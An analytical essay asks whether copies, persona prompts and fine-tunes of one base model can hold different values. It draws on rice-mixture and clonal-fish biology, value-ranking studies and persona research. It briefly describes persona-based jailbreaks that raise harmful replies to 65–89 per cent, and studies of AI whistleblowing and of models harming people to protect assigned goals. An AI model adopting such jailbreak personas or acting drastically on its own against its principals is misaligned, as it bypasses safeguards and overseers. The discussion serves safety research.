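# Whether copies and fine-tunes of one base model can provide genuine value diversity

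## What would count as genuine value diversity among copies?

A population of AI systems has diverse values when its members do not all resolve conflicts between goods in the same way. Some writers on AI safety recommend such diversity for the same reason farmers mix crop varieties, because a disease that destroys one variety may spare another. But many assistants now in use descend from a few large language models, and one model can run as thousands of assistants at once, under different names and instructions. Whether those assistants can differ in a way that makes anyone safer depends on how developers produce them and what counts as a difference.

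### How one model becomes many assistants

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. The resulting base model can continue a sermon, a court judgment or a forum argument, and it has no settled role. Every model that developers later make from it starts with these weights, so they all share the same pretraining text and its gaps.

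Post-training is all the training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and reinforces those that score well. Developers deliberately try to instil values at this stage, often using a written constitution or specification. According to Lawfare, they may use the document to guide the production of artificial training examples, include it in the model's written reasoning, or score the model against it afterwards.

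A fine-tune is any model made by training a base model further. Ordinary commercial assistants are fine-tunes, and so is a version of one that a bank trains further on its own documents. Siblings are models made from the same base by different post-training, so their weights differ. Even running the same recipe twice with the examples in a different order usually produces slightly different weights, which is a small case of developmental variation.

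Copies are running instances with exactly the same weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2024) that every server loads the same model file, which never changes after launch. Copies can still behave differently because the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, and because they receive different inputs. Instances of a model have separate contexts and no common memory, as the essay *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* points out, and many exist only long enough to finish one subtask. Two copies that have read different files may well reach different conclusions, but their weights stay the same, and the difference lasts only as long as the text that produced it.

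A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described character, and an assistant given one is still a copy. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, allows operators (businesses that build products on Claude) to assign a persona, but not to make the model abandon its core principles while playing it. Anthropic therefore intends a persona to change the model's name and manner while its values stay the same, though the document provides no measurements of whether this happens.

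Copies, prompted personas and fine-tunes of one base model together make up its variants.

### Five assistants and a concealed defect

Suppose five firms work for the same manufacturer of gas heaters, and each firm uses an AI assistant built on the same base model. The manufacturer's files show that an ageing valve leaks carbon monoxide and that managers cut this finding from their report to the regulator. Each assistant comes across the files during routine work.

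| Assistant of | How it came about | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| the auditor | copy of a post-trained model | only its input and chance |
| the insurer | copy of that same model | persona prompt: a cautious risk officer |
| the publicity agency | copy of that same model | persona prompt: a loyal spokesman |
| the law firm | fine-tune | weights, after training that stressed confidentiality |
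| the testing laboratory | fine-tune | weights, after training that stressed public safety |

Each assistant can do more than stay silent or raise the alarm. The hospital vignettes in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) give a useful scale of responses, in which a Dr Bauer learns of a matter and tells nobody, the compliance department, the authorities, or a newspaper. An assistant can also raise its concern with the client or decline to continue.

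It is not obvious that an AI system should go straight to the regulator. In a similar case, where Claude discovers during a task that an operator is running a massive fraud, Anthropic favors raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic unilateral action. The model may lack context that would explain the evidence, it often cannot consult anyone, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. If the evidence in the heater case is sound, the defect could kill someone, and one clear objection from any of the five assistants would bring it to light, then the serious failure is that all five continue without objecting.

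### What a value profile is

A system's value profile is the pattern of priorities that its choices show when goods conflict. Nearly every assistant will endorse confidentiality, honesty and the protection of strangers when asked about each one separately. The heater files make these goods conflict, so an assistant's choice there shows which ones it prioritizes.

*Are We Aligned?* (2025) tested which values models put first in specific contexts. The models consistently favoured safety over human autonomy and transparency. Most also put privacy and fairness above performance, though WizardLM-2-8x22B several times chose performance over fairness. The Gemini-flash models and phi-4 showed no clear priority between fairness and privacy, expressing no preference in more than half of their responses.

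Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how such choices become a ranking. They worked with sixteen values, among them truthfulness, privacy and justice. Their models first compared the values in the abstract, two at a time, and then picked actions in 3,000 written dilemmas that set the values against each other. Counting the wins gives two rankings from 1 to 16, the stated and the revealed. To compare them the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which for sixteen values without ties is

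ρ = 1 − Σd² / 680,

where d is the distance between a value's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1.

The same measure could compare two siblings, but it doesn't show where in the ranking they differ, which is what matters for safety. If the law firm's assistant puts confidentiality first and protection of life second, and the laboratory's assistant reverses those two but agrees on everything else, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.997. That score makes them near-duplicates, yet the law firm's assistant keeps quiet about the heaters and the laboratory's does not. Two assistants can also disagree widely about creativity and adaptability, and so have a low ρ, but act alike in every case where lives are at stake.

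Tone, knowledge and skill are separate from the profile. The publicity agency's assistant may write warmly, the law firm's may know the disclosure statutes, and the laboratory's may be better at reading a pressure curve. If the auditor's assistant stays silent because it did not recognise a leak in the data, its silence reflects a lack of skill. A fair comparison requires telling all five assistants plainly that the valve leaks and that people will die, then checking whether their choices still differ.

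### The case for diversity and the doubt about copies

If all AI systems rank goods alike, they all share any error in the ranking, while a mixed population may include some systems that get the case right. Systems with different priorities can also check one another, as when the laboratory's assistant questions a file that the law firm's assistant let pass. Nobody yet knows which values are best, and a mixed population keeps in use alternatives that would be lost in a value monoculture, a population whose members all have nearly the same value profile.

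Variants of one base model start from the same weights, so they may all share a fault from pretraining. Prompts and further training may change the values an assistant professes without changing what it does in a real conflict. If a second assistant has the same fault as the first, it doesn't provide a second check, so counting assistants overstates the number of independent judgements.

*A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each leading laboratory create many kinds of AI from many constitutions instead of writing a single one. It argues that this would reduce risk, add political legitimacy, create value of its own and avoid locking in one set of values. The obvious cheap way for one laboratory to do this would be to post-train one base model many times, but it is doubtful whether the resulting models would have genuinely different values. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable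 value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed open models through reinforcement learning and found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects on value trade-offs than the choice of feedback data or alignment method. They also found large shifts early in training, so the base model does not fully determine these trade-offs.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that models from one provider generally prioritise values in similar ways. This is weaker evidence on inheritance, because such models may share a specification and a training method as well as pretraining data. For some values, the individual model also mattered more than the provider. The researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a 2020 post that advanced systems would probably be similar enough that either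 all would be safe or none would. Anyone confident of having found the best values will ask why a developer should not copy them into every system.

### Four tests

Copies have genuine value diversity when their value profiles differ in ways that are stable, carry over to new situations and to action, and make serious failures less likely to coincide. Each of these conditions can be tested.

1. The difference persists across rewordings of the question and across time.
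2. It carries over to situations that nobody trained or prompted the systems for.
3. It carries over from stated opinion to action.
4. The systems' serious failures do not coincide.

Stability is hard to establish because a questionnaire can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract comparisons, the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. A forced choice would have produced a full ranking from the same models. Two variants that seem to disagree may therefore both have been nearly indifferent, with the wording tipping them in opposite directions. A sound test would present the question about the heaters in many forms, allow abstention, and be repeated weeks later. A copy has frozen weights and no memory, so any lasting difference has to come from a prompt that someone supplies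 each time, such as the line about the cautious risk officer, without which the insurer's assistant would be the same as the auditor's.

The second test is whether a value carries over to cases unlike those in training. A developer might train the laboratory's assistant on hundreds of cases about faulty appliances and get a model that reports only faulty appliances. If the model has come to rank the safety of strangers above a client's wishes, it should also speak up about a falsified drug trial, where the same conflict arises. Anthropic expects even narrow training to affect behaviour more broadly, though not always as intended. A model that learns to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even where this does not serve the person, might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This would also count as carry-over, even though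 nobody chose the value.

The carry-over from stated values to action fails at two stages, the first of which is between general principles and concrete cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a standard psychological questionnaire on values with their answers to concrete conflicts. Abstract values concerned with the social system tended to lose priority in the concrete cases, while practical and personal values tended to gain it. If variants drift the same way, five assistants that answer a questionnaire differently could judge the heater files more alike. Mahajan and colleagues found that the match between stated and revealed rankings depends heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings (ρ) rose from about 0.2 to about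 0.7 when only the questions behind the stated ranking allowed abstention. When both sets of questions allowed it, ρ fell to zero or below for many models.

The second stage is between choosing an action on paper and taking it. Even the revealed preferences in these studies are answers to written dilemmas. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gets closer to conduct by holding one conflict fixed, between a goal and the harm needed to preserve it, and varying the setting from a single-word answer to many turns of tool use. Reporting wrongdoing can be tested in the same way. Willison reran a benchmark in which a model keeps a company's internal logs and has an email client, and the score depends on actions such as messaging a newsroom or sending a tip to a government portal. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from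 a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, also examined whistleblowing, among other tendencies, when the two companies tested each other's models. Their settings were simulated, with some outside safeguards switched off, so even sending an email there falls short of emailing a real regulator.

The fourth test concerns the population as a whole, so examining a single assistant cannot settle it. Anthropic notes that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can be "duplicated across conversations", and that its decisions work more like policies than individual choices because many people send it similar messages. Plain copies behave alike almost by construction, so the question is how much prompts and fine-tuning reduce that similarity.

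### Stable differences and a shared failure

The five assistants could do well on stability and still all fail in the heater case. Suppose a researcher gives them the dilemma in twenty wordings over a month. The law firm's assistant always puts confidentiality first, the laboratory's always puts public safety first, and the other three consistently fall in between. Then the real file arrives with a forged note, supposedly from a senior manager, which falsely states that the regulator already knows about the valve. All five assistants have inherited from the base model a tendency to treat a senior person's assurance as settling the matter, and none of the twenty wordings included such an assurance. They still rank confidentiality and safety as differently as before, but all five carry on with their work. If the file contained a forged test report instead of the note, the same tendency could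 lead all five to accuse an innocent client.

Some invented figures show what this costs. Let each assistant wrongly stay silent in one case out of ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in 0.1⁵ of cases, or one in 100,000. Now let a shared failure, one with a common cause, silence all five with probability c, and let each fail separately with probability q in the remaining cases. Then

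P(all five silent) = c + (1 − c)q⁵.

Suppose five assistants built on the same base have a probability c of all failing from a shared cause, and each otherwise fails independently with probability q. If c is 0.05 and q is about 0.053, each assistant fails one time in ten, just as it would if q were 0.1 and there were no shared cause, so testing them individually would not reveal the difference. But all five fail together about one time in twenty, some 5,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding more assistants from the same base hardly helps, because the chance that all of them fail together can't drop below c.

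Value diversity was supposed to provide protection, but it didn't protect the owners of the heaters, because the five assistants' rankings differed everywhere except on the point that decided the case. This is true even if we count over-trusting a manager as a flaw of judgement and say that the assistants did hold different values.

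## How far does the comparison with living populations hold?

The hope that a varied population of AI systems would be safer than a uniform one is based on two findings from biology. Mixed crops often suffer less disease than uniform ones, and even animals with identical genes grow up to behave differently. Each depends on a particular mechanism that may or may not have an equivalent in language models.

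### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Blast is a fungal disease that attacks the leaves and panicles (grain-bearing heads) of rice. It thrives in the cool, wet climate of Yunnan, in south-west China. Farmers there grew hybrid rice, which generally resists blast, and glutinous (sticky) rice, which is highly valued but very susceptible. Those who grew susceptible varieties sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season.

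Zhu Youyong and colleagues reported a large trial of mixed planting in *Nature* in 2000 and described it again in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001). In 1998 farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships, covering 812 hectares. In 1999 the trial grew to ten townships and 3,342 hectares. The farmers kept the usual spacing of the hybrid rice and added one row of glutinous rice after every four hybrid rows, or after every six on some farms in 1999. At 15 survey sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999, the researchers divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone, and recorded the percentage of panicle branches that had died.

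In 1998, blast was 94 to 99 per cent less severe on glutinous rice grown in the mixture than on glutinous rice grown alone, and the results for 1999 were similar. The hybrid rice, which already had little disease, benefited less. Its blast severity fell by 1 to 25 per cent in the first year and by 59 per cent on average in the second. By then the farmers no longer needed to spray against blast. The mixed fields also produced between 826 and 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than fields of hybrid rice alone. This somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing, because the mixed fields had the same density of hybrid plants plus extra rows of glutinous rice. The glutinous rice yielded 89 per cent more than when grown alone, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute.

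Later trials found the same pattern, though not always as strongly. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* reports that panicle blast on glutinous rice fell by more than 90 per cent. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* reports that, in a trial with two of the original varieties, the share of diseased panicles fell from 22 to 9 per cent in the glutinous rice and did not change significantly in the hybrid.

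The arrangement of the plants mattered too. In 1997 Zhu's team planted different varieties in adjacent small fields, and the fields with susceptible rice still suffered severe disease. Farmers elsewhere in the county planted the varieties in alternating rows within one field, as some of their neighbours had done since about 1983.

### Why the mixture protected the rice

Blast spreads by spores, and a spore that lands on a resistant plant usually comes to nothing. Chris Mundt, a plant pathologist who worked on the trial, writes in the same volume that the greater distance between plants of the same type is probably the most important reason why mixtures work. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that one diseased spot produces R new spots per generation when every plant is susceptible. If only a proportion m of the plants is susceptible and the spores land at random, it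 produces mR. With a generation time of T, the growth rate of the disease in the mixture is

r_mixed = ln(mR)/T = r_pure + (1/T) ln m,

where r_pure = ln(R)/T is the rate in a pure stand. K. J. Leonard derived a relation of this form in 1969, and experiments on several cereal diseases have since confirmed it. The saving compounds with each generation. When one plant in five is susceptible, the fungus has after three generations only 1/125 of the diseased spots it would have had in a pure stand.

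This mechanism works only when a threat spreads from one member to the next. In the heater example, each of the five assistants read the forged note directly from the manufacturer's files, so none could shield another as a row of hybrid rice shields the glutinous row behind it. Dilution could work for errors that assistants pass to each other, for instance when one writes a false claim into a report and the next relies on it. But when a weakness comes from the base model and its trigger reaches every assistant separately, a mixture helps only if some of its members lack the weakness.

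A rice farmer can also lose a tenth of the panicles and still harvest the rest, whereas a single AI system may do serious harm by itself.

Even among crops, variety protects only when the varieties differ in ways that affect the disease. The glutinous rice in Yunnan and the hybrids belong largely to different subspecies. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that part of the benefit came from their contrasting immune systems, since fungal strains specialised on one type were less virulent on the other. A difference that helps against one disease may do nothing against another, or make it worse. The wheat mixtures in *Mix and manage* had less blast on average than pure stands, but they tended to show more symptoms of a second disease.

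### Near-identical rice with different resistance genes

A set of rice lines bred in Japan may be the closest agricultural parallel to a set of fine-tunes. In the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, S. Koizumi describes how breeders crossed different resistance genes into one popular variety, Sasanishiki, then bred the offspring of each cross back to Sasanishiki five to eight times. This produced nine lines that were nearly identical to Sasanishiki except for the added gene. Farmers could then sow several lines together and sell the harvest as one kind of rice.

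The mixtures worked even though the plants shared almost all of their genetic background. Across the Japanese trials that Koizumi collected, two-component mixtures reduced leaf blast by 48 per cent on average and panicle blast by 24 per cent. Ten-component mixtures reduced them by 74 and 41 per cent. Variants with a common origin can therefore still protect each other. One altered gene can be enough if the pathogen's success depends on that gene.

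However, the protection was fragile. Farmers began to grow a mixture of three lines in 1995, and in 1996 researchers isolated a strain of blast that could attack all three. Breeders added a fourth line in 1997, but by 1998 a strain that could attack it had also appeared. No line was then fully resistant to every strain in the prefecture. Little damage followed, which Koizumi attributes to the rarity of the new strains, unfavorable weather for the fungus, and one fungicide spray a season. But general resistance slows an infection without stopping it, and every line had inherited Sasanishiki's weak form of it, so the lines had little other protection once their special resistance genes failed. Koizumi concludes that the mixtures need a better shared genetic background and more component lines.

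### How animals with the same genes come to differ

Living populations vary for several reasons. Mutation alters genes at random, and sexual reproduction recombines the parents' genes differently in each child. Animals also differ because of their environment, including their food, the temperature and the other animals around them. Small random events in cells and tissues can also make two bodies develop differently.

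Studies of human twins try to measure these contributions. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If r_I and r_F are the correlations of a trait within identical and fraternal pairs, the simplest estimate of its heritability is

h² = 2(r_I − r_F).

If a trait's correlation were 0.6 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, its heritability would be 0.5, so genetic differences would account for half of the variation in that population. The share of variation that even identical twins do not have in common would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which includes the effects of separate experiences, developmental chance and measurement error.

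A clonal species lets researchers study that unshared part directly. The Amazon molly is a small, all-female fish whose daughters are clones of their mother. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, housed some newborn mollies alone from birth and let others spend their first 7 or 28 days in a group of four. At seven weeks they filmed each of the 94 fish four times in an empty arena and measured how far it swam. They then calculated the repeatability of the behaviour,

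R = V_among / (V_among + V_within),

where V_among is the variance between individuals and V_within is the variance between one individual's own trials. If all the fish were interchangeable, R would be zero however much each one varied from day to day. It came out at roughly 0.3. Fish with early company were no more individual than fish without it, and the overall amount of variation was close to what the team had seen in a related species that is not clonal. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in an *Author Correction*, reported that they had originally matched some body sizes to the wrong fish. The corrected analysis showed that smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main findings held.

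These differences start early. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 mollies in separate tanks every three seconds, for 11 hours a day, through the first 70 days of their lives. On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65. The fish's behaviour then diverged further, and each fish's behaviour in the first week predicted its behaviour in the tenth. Neither body size nor the mother's identity explained the differences. The researchers suspect influences from before birth, but acknowledge that the fish may have had slightly different experiences in the hours before they reached their tanks. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, found that individual mollies also differed consistently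 in the size of their broods and offspring.

Experience can widen such gaps. Freund and colleagues (2013) kept forty mice of one inbred strain in a single large, complex enclosure. According to the review *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability*, the mice came to differ markedly over several months in how much of it they explored, and those that ranged more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that roaming accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in new neurons. Its explanation is that each mouse's actions determined which parts of the shared environment it encountered. In a later experiment with 38 mice, described in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, the differences again grew over twelve weeks, as some mice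 kept roaming widely while others settled down.

The mice lived together, so rank and rivalry may have helped to separate them, as Bierbach and colleagues point out. That can't be the general explanation, because the solitary fish developed individual differences without direct contact. However, all these studies measured traits such as movement and breeding, and a molly that swims more than its sister may be just as vulnerable to the same parasite. The studies show that the differences meet the first of the four tests of diversity, stability, but not whether different individuals would survive different threats.

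### What corresponds in a language model

An animal's genes correspond most naturally to the recipe for training a model, which includes its architecture, training text and training procedure. The finished weights correspond to the grown animal, including whatever it has learned. Copying a model is therefore more like duplicating an adult animal together with its memories, which never happens in nature, than like cloning a fish. A cloned fish starts again as an embryo and goes through its own development.

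| Source of variety in animals | Nearest counterpart in models | Scope among variants of one base model |
|---|---|---|
| genes | training recipe | only the post-training recipe can vary |
| chance in development | random seed of a training run | only the post-training seed can vary |
| experience | context and stored memory | can vary between any two instances |

Copies have no further development during which they could diverge. If a researcher gives a hundred copies the same dilemma and the same prompt, ten times each, random sampling may make the answers vary, but all of that variation is like the variation within a single fish that swims further on some days than on others. No copy has a lasting tendency of its own, so the repeatability R is zero. Random sampling might make one of the five assistants speak up about the heaters, but nobody could predict which one or rely on it to do so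 again.

Separate training runs do go through something like development. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, mainly the starting values of the weights and the order in which the model sees its training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each size, on the same data and with the same settings. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training error.

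Underneath the similar averages, the models often gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement on individual multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance alone would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Between seeds it peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give different answers to three questions out of eight.

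That is real developmental variation, but it is weak evidence about values. The largest of these models had 410 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the questions tested knowledge and reasoning. On many questions, a small model gives several answers similar probabilities, so a slight difference in training may be enough to change its answer. The study also tested gender bias, and those results varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

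A further problem is that much of the developmental variation seems to arise in pretraining, which variants of one base model share. The seeds in *PolyPythias* governed pretraining, so its 50 models are separate base models rather than variants of one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models from the same pretraining run were the most alike. Models that shared only a recipe were clearly less alike, and models from different recipes were only slightly less alike than those. A different post-training seed gives a variant some development of its own, but only after most of its development has already happened.

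Context is the closest thing a copy has to experience. Within a long task, a copy's earlier choices affect what it reads later, much as a mouse's roaming affected what it encountered later, though the mouse's brain keeps the change and the copy's weights do not. Someone can prolong the effect by giving the copy stored notes to read at the start of each session. Two copies with different notes might then diverge over months, but the owner can also erase the notes or paste them into a thousand other copies. Experiments on prompts are needed to test whether context changes a copy's priorities or mainly its manner.

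Heritability should be applied to models with care, because it describes the causes of differences within one population and so depends on what varies there. Among cloned mollies it is zero, because they have no genetic differences, even though genes are why they are all fish. Similarly, a researcher who compares a hundred fine-tunes of one base model will trace every difference between them to post-training, prompts or chance. This would not show that the base model has little influence on their values. To measure that influence, the researcher would have to include several base models, as Murthy and colleagues did.

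### Variation by design

Developers can choose how fine-tunes differ, so the comparison with animals understates what is possible in this respect. Mutation is undirected, and natural selection acts only on the variants that happen to arise. A developer can decide that one fine-tune should put public safety first and another confidentiality, write training examples for each, and test whether the training worked. Plant breeders also direct variation, but the Japanese teams needed many generations of crossing to change one gene in a fixed genetic background, and they could use only resistance genes that already existed in rice.

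Training can also change a model more than upbringing can change an animal. A molly grows into a molly however it is raised, because its genes limit what experience can do. A developer can adjust every weight in a model and keep training for as long as the budget allows, until in principle little of the base model is left. The evidence from twins and clones therefore cannot set an upper limit on how different two models from the same base might become. It is also a poor guide to the lower limit, since a developer can stop after light training that changes little except tone. Researchers need to study models directly to measure how much post-training changes them in practice.

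Directed variation is limited to the differences that designers think of. The Japanese breeders chose their lines by the resistance genes they knew, and within a few years the fungus had evolved combinations that overcame them. Undirected variation is mostly useless, but it occasionally includes a defence against an unforeseen threat. In the heater example, the developers made the assistants differ over confidentiality and safety but did not think to vary how far they trust a senior manager. Separate pretraining runs would probably produce more unplanned differences of that kind, but the resulting assistants would no longer be variants of one base model.

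## Do prompts and personas give copies different values?

Copies can differ only through chance or through the text they read. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which gives the operator's standing instructions for every conversation and may include a persona. The messages so far, any files the copy has opened and any stored notes come after it. The model receives all of this as one long passage.

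Chance enters when the software picks each word from the model's probabilities, which it calculates from a score z_i for every candidate word i:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring word, while a high temperature gives unlikely words a real chance. Raising it makes all copies more erratic, but only the text they are given could make them differ consistently. Whether calling the insurer's assistant a cautious risk officer changes its priorities depends on how a persona prompt affects the model's processing.

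### How a persona prompt acts on the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A persona prompt works by changing these activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used five prompts for each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. In every role, each model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character, which gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

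The roles differed along surprisingly few directions in that space. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The main one was almost the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and characters such as bards and ghosts towards the other. The ordinary assistant, with no persona, lay almost at the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "assistant axis" as

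a = h_assistant − h_roles,

where h_assistant is the average activation when the model answers as itself and h_roles the average when it fully plays a role.

To test whether the axis influences behaviour, the researchers shifted the models' activations along it while the models were writing. Shifting them away from the assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. For example, when a prompt described Qwen as an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after the shift it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

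Workplace personas mostly lie near the assistant end. When prompted to take a role such as researcher, debugger or lawyer, the unaltered models typically accepted it but still described themselves as language models that could, for example, offer legal advice. A cautious risk officer is probably a persona of this kind, in which case the insurer's assistant is much the same as the auditor's, with an added instruction to be careful.

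More extreme personas can change behaviour drastically. Lu and colleagues tested three models with prompts from a collection of persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The prompts raised the rate of harmful replies from between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent to between 65 and 89 per cent. Because they were designed to defeat the models' safeguards, they show how far a persona can change a copy's behaviour but are a poor guide to what ordinary personas do.

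The range of characters a model can play seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers ran the same role-played answers through the base version of Gemma, they found nearly the same main directions as in the post-trained version. A persona prompt therefore seems to select a character from the range that every copy already has.

Developers also have a reason to limit that range. Lu and colleagues tested a safeguard called activation capping, which changes the activations h in a layer to

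h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If that position falls below a threshold τ, the formula moves it back up to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent with no loss on tests of ability. A developer who used it would have a safer assistant, but operators would have less power to make copies differ through personas.

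### Persona collapse

Most of those roles were simple characters. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2026) examined what happens when a model plays a whole population of people described in detail. The researchers combined 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, occupation, hobbies and levels of five personality traits, into 2,000 profiles, and discarded 856 that were incomplete or contradictory. Eight models then played the remaining 1,144 personas. Each persona answered a 44-statement personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote an introduction to itself. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

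Someone's 44 answers can be treated as a point in a space of 44 dimensions, so a population forms a cloud of points. The researchers measured three properties of each cloud. Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one persona close by:

Coverage = (1/N) Σ_j 1[d_j ≤ r_j]

Here N is the number of people, d_j is the distance from person j to the nearest persona, and r_j is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other person, for a fixed k. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

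Uniformity describes how evenly the points are spread. A score near 0.5 means they are scattered about as irregularly as random points, and a score near 1 means they form tight clumps. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, about four times as many if they lie on a flat surface, and more still in higher dimensions.

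For the moral ratings the researchers also calculated how many of the five answer options a population effectively used,

E = 1 / Σ_c p_c²,

where p_c is the share of personas choosing option c. E is 1 if all personas give the same answer and 5 if they use all the options equally.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Moral options used (E) | Variance in moral ratings explained by politics |
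|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | not measured | not measured |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 2.99 | 0.4% |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.27 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 1.20 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 2.01 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 1.83 | 0.2% |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 1.95 | 0.3% |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.21 | 0.3% |
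| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 2.86 | 0.3% |

In seven of the eight models, the personas formed tighter clumps than people do, and their complexity was between 4.6 and 7.3, compared with 14.4 for humans. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-playing model, had a complexity of 22.3, but its personas came near only 6 per cent of the human respondents and followed their assigned traits poorly. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 increased coverage and complexity slowly, and both stayed well below the human level.

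The design of the profiles may explain part of this result. Each profile assigned a low, neutral or high level to five personality traits, and the questionnaire measures those same five traits. If a model only translated the assigned levels into answers, its answers would vary along about five dimensions, which is close to what most of the models showed. If so, the personas followed their instructions, but the other 21 attributes made little difference to their answers.

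The models also exaggerated the traits. In Qwen3-32B, personas high and low in a trait were on average 13.7 standard deviations apart, while psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". The comparison with ordinary groups of people is a little unfair, because the profiles specified whether each persona was high or low in the trait. Still, an operator who asks for a cautious assistant may get one whose caution is exaggerated.

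### Politics and moral judgement

The moral ratings matter more for value diversity than the personality test. An assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variance in these ratings in any model, and even that may overstate its influence. The profiles divided political views into four groups, and a random division of 1,144 personas into four groups would explain on average 3/1143, or about 0.26 per cent, of the variance. Most of the measured values are close to that, so the assigned politics had almost no effect on the ratings.

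Political personas may still affect moral judgement in other settings. Xiao and colleagues told the model to let the persona's identity shape its judgements, but also to act as "an impartial, third-person observer" and decide whether the narrator of a dispute or the other people involved were wrong. The instruction to be impartial could well have led the model to set the persona's politics aside. They also had no human ratings of the same dilemmas. Many private disputes have no obvious left-wing or right-wing answer, so politics might explain very little of the variation among people too. A fairer test would put political questions to the personas and ask each one to give its own view.

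A narrow range of personalities did not always come with a narrow range of moral answers, either. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on literary characters. This training narrowed its personality answers until 84 per cent were the neutral option, yet the effective number of moral options it used rose from 2.99 to 4.27. HER-32B, which is Qwen3-32B after role-play training and then reinforcement learning, showed a similar contrast. CoSER-Qwen-32B, which had only the role-play training, used about as many moral options as its parent. Qwen3-4B was at the other extreme, and all 1,144 of its personas agreed on 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

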